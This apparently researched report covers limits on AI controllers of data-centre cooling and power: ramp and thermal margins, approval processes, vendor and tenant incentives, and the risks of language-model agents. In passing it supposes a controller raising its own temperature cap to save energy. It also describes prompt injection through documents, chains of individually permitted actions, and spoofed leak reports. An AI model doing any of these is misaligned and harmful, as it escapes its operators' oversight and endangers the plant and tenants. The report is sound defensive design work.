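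The terms utilities set for the Phoenix trial give an idea of what such a site might face. The cluster had to cut its average load by 25%, take 15 minutes to ramp down and another 15 to ramp up, and stay below its earlier load after the event. The last condition prevents a new peak from paused jobs all resuming at once. In London, each request included a target, a start time, a duration and ramp limits. These were trial terms, and binding rules will differ between regions.

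Once a power reduction is in a contract, it is a hard limit that the site must meet even if the AI fails halfway through. A handback that simply released the paused jobs would break the contract, so the local controller needs its own caps that stay in force until the event ends.

Large training jobs can change a site's power draw faster than ramp limits allow. If a 100 MW site ran one large training job with the swings Microsoft measured, its draw could rise by 37.5 MW in two seconds. The Phoenix terms allowed less than two percentage points a minute. Five-minute averages would hide such swings, so a site could meet its target for average power and still break its ramp limit. Grid operators also have to absorb sudden drops, such as the 1.5 GW fall in Northern Virginia in July 2024.

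Patel and colleagues suggest running the GPUs more slowly, or arranging the training so that fewer of them wait at the same time. Batteries can smooth the remaining changes in power. Spreading a rise of 37.5 MW evenly over a minute takes 37.5 × 60 / 2 = 1,125 MJ, or about 310 kWh. The site uses that much energy in 11 seconds, but the battery has to deliver it at up to 37.5 MW. An AI controller allowed to start and stop large jobs therefore needs limits on both total power and how fast it changes.

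### Extra load uses up cooling margin

Extra power becomes heat, so loosening a power limit also affects temperature. Stojkovic and colleagues studied Microsoft data centres with tens of thousands of GPUs over three warm months. At an outside temperature of 35 °C, the intake air at one server in a hot region was about 2 °C warmer when the data centre was busy than when it was quiet. A rise of that size would use up most of the 2.3 °C margin in the earlier example of a first temperature limit.

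More servers also need more air. At 80% fan speed, each of the newer servers in the study moves about half a cubic metre a second, so ten need about five. If the cooling units can't supply that much, warm air leaks into the cold aisle.

Two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the 1,000 kW feeder supplies the hall from the ride-through calculation, where the emergency limit is 32 °C and the chillers need 300 seconds to restart. At ordinary load, the hall would have this long before it reached the limit:

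| | Hall at 24.5 °C | Hall at 25.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 105 servers | 348 seconds | 302 seconds |
| 115 servers | 318 seconds | 276 seconds |

A power team could add ten servers, and a cooling team could raise the temperature by one degree. Each team, checking only its own change, would find that the chillers would come back on before the hall overheated. With both changes, the hall would overheat 24 seconds before the chillers came back on.

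The right basis for calculating the temperature limit is also the power cap, not ordinary load. At a shared peak of 1,000 kW, only the cooler setting leaves the full 300 seconds, however many servers there are. If the limit is based on the cap, adding servers under the same cap can't make it unsafe, so engineers need to recalculate it only when the cap, the hall or the cooling plant changes. Lowering the cap to cut the load to 600 kW as soon as cooling fails would also extend the 300 seconds to 500.

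Saving power can make the hottest chip hotter. Stojkovic and colleagues found that running a language model on two GPUs instead of eight lowered the server's total power but raised the temperature of the hottest GPU, because each active GPU had more work. They also compared 100,000 random ways of placing 80 workloads in two rows. Peak power was 27% higher in the worst placement for power than in the best, and the worst placement for temperature pushed a GPU past 85 °C, where GPUs start to slow themselves down. Peak power and temperature weren't correlated, so an AI that chose placements by power alone could easily choose a hot one.

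The TAPAS system checks both limits before it places a workload or sends a request to a server. In a one-hour experiment that emulated two rows of servers, it lowered peak row power by 23% and maximum temperature by 17%, which its developers estimate could make room for up to 40% more capacity. The experiment used recorded power readings in place of half the workloads and was too short to include a heatwave. The result supports checking the two limits together, but an operator couldn't use the 40% estimate to set the number of servers allowed.

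Most designers still treat cooling and power separately. *Joint Cooling and Computing Optimization for Language Model Serving* notes that most research on the energy used by inference leaves explicit thermal limits out of its scheduling. Until that changes, operators can consider the two together in their approval process. A request to raise the power cap should include a new calculation of the highest safe temperature, and a request to raise the temperature should be based on servers drawing all the power the cap allows.

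## Who may change the limits, and what the software can reach

An approval process for limits has little value if the AI controller, or an engineer at its vendor, can change a limit without approval. If a controller rewarded for saving energy could change its own temperature cap, raising the cap would often be the easiest way to save energy.

### Separating the AI from its limits

The simplest safeguard is to give the AI and the engineers separate accounts. The AI's account can only write values to a list of setpoints, and only a named engineer's account can change the limits. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, recommends that logs record the AI under its own identity, distinct from those of people and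 other machines. If the AI uses an engineer's login, it can do everything the engineer can, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them raised a limit.

The limits belong in the local controller, which can still check commands if the cloud software is faulty or an attacker controls it. In NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification*, for example, the building management system (the site's own control software) writes the current limit for each circuit, and NVIDIA's cluster software only reads it. The two systems exchange values through a message server, so the site also has to configure that server to reject any limit from the cluster software.

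Some settings indirectly act as limits. The filter in the Trane trials gives a weight, α, to the spread between forecasts. If a vendor's update lowered α, the water could run warmer even if the cap stayed the same. Changes to α, the tolerance before a handback and the permitted age of sensor data therefore need the same approval as changes to the cap.

The record of each approval should give the old and new values, the weather and load they apply to, the evidence, the model version, and the names of the requester and the approver, who should be different people. The local controller can enforce this by refusing any new limit that lacks a matching approval.

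Temporary changes need an expiry time. Suppose a chiller is under repair for a weekend, and the operations manager raises the water cap from 47 °F to 48 °F until Monday at 08:00. The local controller should store that time, because a cloud instruction to restore the cap might never arrive. It should hand control to the rule-based sequence before restoring the 47 °F cap, as with any rollback to a tighter limit. Any extension should need a new approval. A change renewed five times has become permanent without the evidence that a permanent change requires.

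Protection against physical damage should be even more independent. IEC 61511, a functional-safety standard for process plants such as refineries, generally calls for protective systems to be separate from ordinary controls so that one fault can't disable both. Most cooling setpoints don't need this separation, but a chiller's freeze protection and a circuit's breaker do. Neither the AI nor the local controller should be able to change the point at which these protections trip.

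### Who gains and who bears the risk

In many data centres, one company runs the building and its tenants own the servers. Suppose the operator pays for the cooling, and a looser limit saves 10 kW, or about $7,000 a year at $80 per MWh. The AI's vendor takes 30% of the savings. The looser limit also adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outage that would cost the tenants $10 million, of which the operator would refund $500,000. These figures are illustrative:

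| | Share of savings per year | Expected outage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $4,900 | $500 |
| Vendor | $2,100 | None |
| Tenants | None | $9,500 |

The change costs $3,000 a year more than it saves, but both companies that would decide on it would gain from it. They might sincerely believe that it adds no risk. By the 3/n rule, it would take 3,000 years without an outage to show that the yearly chance of an outage is below 0.1%.

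A larger refund would help, but the change would remain worthwhile for the operator until the refund reached about $4.9 million per outage. Even if the operator gave the tenants all the savings, they would still lose $2,500 a year.

A better contract would guarantee a minimum time before overheating as well as a maximum temperature. The hall in the earlier ride-through example overheats after 400 seconds if it starts at 22 °C, and after 280 seconds if it starts at 25 °C. Both starting temperatures satisfy a contract that promises a maximum of 27 °C. If the contract also promised at least 300 seconds, the operator would need the tenants' agreement to run the hall at 25 °C. Tenants could also ask for notice of each loosening step and a count of handbacks.

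A vendor paid a fixed fee does not gain directly from looser limits, although it may still want a large saving to advertise. CISA advises operators to negotiate for details of a product's AI features and for control over when to disable them. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms protect the operator from the vendor, and tenants need similar terms in their own contracts with the operator.

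If the tenants pay the actual electricity bill, the operator gains nothing from looser limits and may be blamed for an outage, so it could keep the limits tight long after the evidence supports loosening them.

### Optimisers and language-model agents

The controller in the Trane trials made twelve decisions every five minutes, each within a listed range, so engineers could write down every command it might give. It could choose a bad water temperature but couldn't open a breaker, because none of the twelve decisions controlled one.

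In a language-model agent, the model writes text, and the software around it turns some of that text into calls to tools, which might search a manual, read an alarm log, run a script or write a setpoint. The model receives the result and chooses its next call. The agent can therefore do work that an optimiser can't, such as finding out why a pump keeps stopping, but its possible actions are much harder to list.

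| | Numerical optimiser | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor readings | Readings, documents, messages and results from tools |
| Output | Values for listed setpoints | Any call that its tools accept |
| Typical error | A bad forecast near a limit | An invented value, or obedience to text in a document |
| Limits needed | Ranges, rates of change and predicted outcomes | The same, plus tools, network reach and sequences of actions |

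If the agent can affect the plant only by sending setpoints through the optimiser's gateway, the numerical checks work as well for the agent as for the optimiser. A cap of 45 °F blocks a request for 54 °F whichever system sends it. Most of the additional risk comes from the agent's other tools.

The site should give the agent a short list of narrow tools. A tool that sets one temperature is much safer than one that runs any script, because a script can do whatever its account permits. The agent's computer should also have no network route to breakers, safety devices or the settings that define the limits. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard because the model may not follow them.

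Documents are a particular hazard because an agent may follow instructions in them. A commissioning manual might tell engineers to disable the low-flow alarm before a test, and an agent that reads it while investigating a fault could disable the alarm on a live plant. An attacker could also plant such an instruction, which is called prompt injection. One remedy is to stop the agent from writing commands for the rest of a session once it has read a document from outside the site.

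Limits on single actions can also allow harmful combinations. Suppose an agent is allowed to silence alarms it judges false and to take one chiller out of service for maintenance. If it mistakenly silences a real alarm on chiller 1 and then takes chiller 2 out of service, it has broken neither rule, but the hall now depends on a failing machine. The local controller needs a rule that covers both steps. For example, it could refuse to release a chiller if any other chiller has raised an alarm in the past day, even if that alarm was silenced.

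CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. It expects language models to be used mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while predictive models work closer to the machines.

### What two products may do without approval

NVIDIA's Mission Control, which manages clusters of AI servers, can respond to a coolant leak without waiting for a person. NVIDIA (2026) describes in a November post how it connects the computing systems, which may have to stop jobs, with the building systems that control power circuits and coolant valves. NVIDIA recommends these responses in its installation guide:

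| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Leak in a network switch tray | Mission Control turns the tray off and requests an inspection |
| Leak in a rack, detected by Mission Control | Mission Control cuts the rack's internal power supply; the building system then disconnects the rack's circuits and closes its coolant valves |
| Leak affecting a row | The building system disconnects every rack in the row and stops its coolant distribution unit |
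| Faulty sensor | Staff inspect it on site |

The guide lists no approval step for any of the shutdowns. This is reasonable for a leak near live electrical equipment, because waiting for approval could cause more damage. The software also follows policies that people set in advance, and the post does not describe a language model choosing the response. Engineers can therefore read and test every response before a leak occurs.

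A false alarm could still disrupt a lot of computing. If a row held eight racks of 120 kW each, the response would shut down 960 kW of computing and might stop a job that also runs on other rows. The post's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, lists policy templates for areas as large as a room or a building. At that scale, a site could require two separate sensors to agree before the power goes off. Extending a policy from a rack to a row lets the software cut power to more equipment, so it should need the same approval as a looser temperature limit.

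The connection also creates a route for attacks. The building system disconnects a rack when Mission Control reports a leak, so someone who took over the cluster software could turn off racks by sending false reports. NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption for the server that carries these messages. The building system could also require confirmation from its own leak sensors before disconnecting more than one rack.

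Honeywell's Forge Cognition has a broader purpose, with AI agents that interpret operating conditions, identify faults and coordinate responses across a building's systems, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Customers can choose manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous operation, and operators can override the system at any time. In autonomous mode it can evidently act without approval, but the article does not list the permitted actions, so it's unclear whether the software can stop a chiller or only adjust a setpoint. The pilot sites include a hotel, a shopping mall and NVIDIA's Voyager campus, none of which the article describes as a data centre.

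A site that adopted such a product would do better to choose a mode for each action than one mode for the whole system. For example, the agents could adjust air temperature within a narrow range without approval, recommend maintenance, and need approval to start or stop machines. Sorting alarms changes nothing in the plant, but it also calls for caution. Forge Cognition's agents classify and verify alarms to reduce false ones, and if they gave a real alarm low priority, operators might respond too late.

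### CISA's advice on active control

CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. Its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so the advice is relevant to cooling. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The guidance recommends limiting direct AI control, not banning it, although a strict reading would rule out most of the direct control described so far. It also recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and suggests using safety thresholds or a second sensor to bring people in when necessary. A cooling optimiser with narrow limits, on-site checks and an automatic return to non-AI control seems compatible with this advice. An agent that could rewrite the fallback rules would be much harder to justify.

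Cooling systems should keep a fixed temperature limit, although CISA says that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. An anomaly detector that continually updates its baseline could fail to flag a hall that warms by 0.1 °C a month. It would still be useful as an extra alarm.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act places extra duties, including risk management and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. One such category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this infrastructure includes data-centre services, but the category applies only if an EU country has formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The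 same AI system would therefore fall outside the category if used by an operator without that status, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

There are good arguments that a cooling optimiser is not a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation. The European Commission excludes systems that improve efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure. The Commission also takes backup systems into account, so an independent local controller strengthens the operator's case. Overheating may also interrupt service without physically damaging the hall, because servers can slow down or turn themselves off.

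However, the amended definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose. According to the European Parliament's summary, the exclusion for optimisation applies if a failure poses no health or safety risk. A cooling optimiser also controls machinery directly. In the European Commission's road-traffic examples, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. The Commission's example of a high-risk system for digital infrastructure is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

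An optimiser probably falls outside the category if other equipment keeps the hall safe when the optimiser fails. Loosening its limits could weaken that argument. In the earlier liquid-cooling example, raising the setpoint from 40 °C to 43.75 °C meant that an AI failure could take the coolant past its limit. The operator would then have to show that such a failure couldn't damage the servers. An agent that verifies safety alarms may be closer to the category than an optimiser, because the Commission counts detecting physical danger and supervising a safety system as safety functions.

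The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle the question, since it states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

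The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Duties for AI built into a product as a safety component apply from 2 August 2028. If the product is machinery, which could include a chiller, the requirements will come through the EU's machinery rules.

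Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly from that date. Systems meant for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Raising a water-temperature cap by one degree seems unlikely to count as a significant change. Moving from advisory mode to direct control, or giving an agent a tool that writes commands, might well count, so an operator should get legal advice before making such a change from December 2027.
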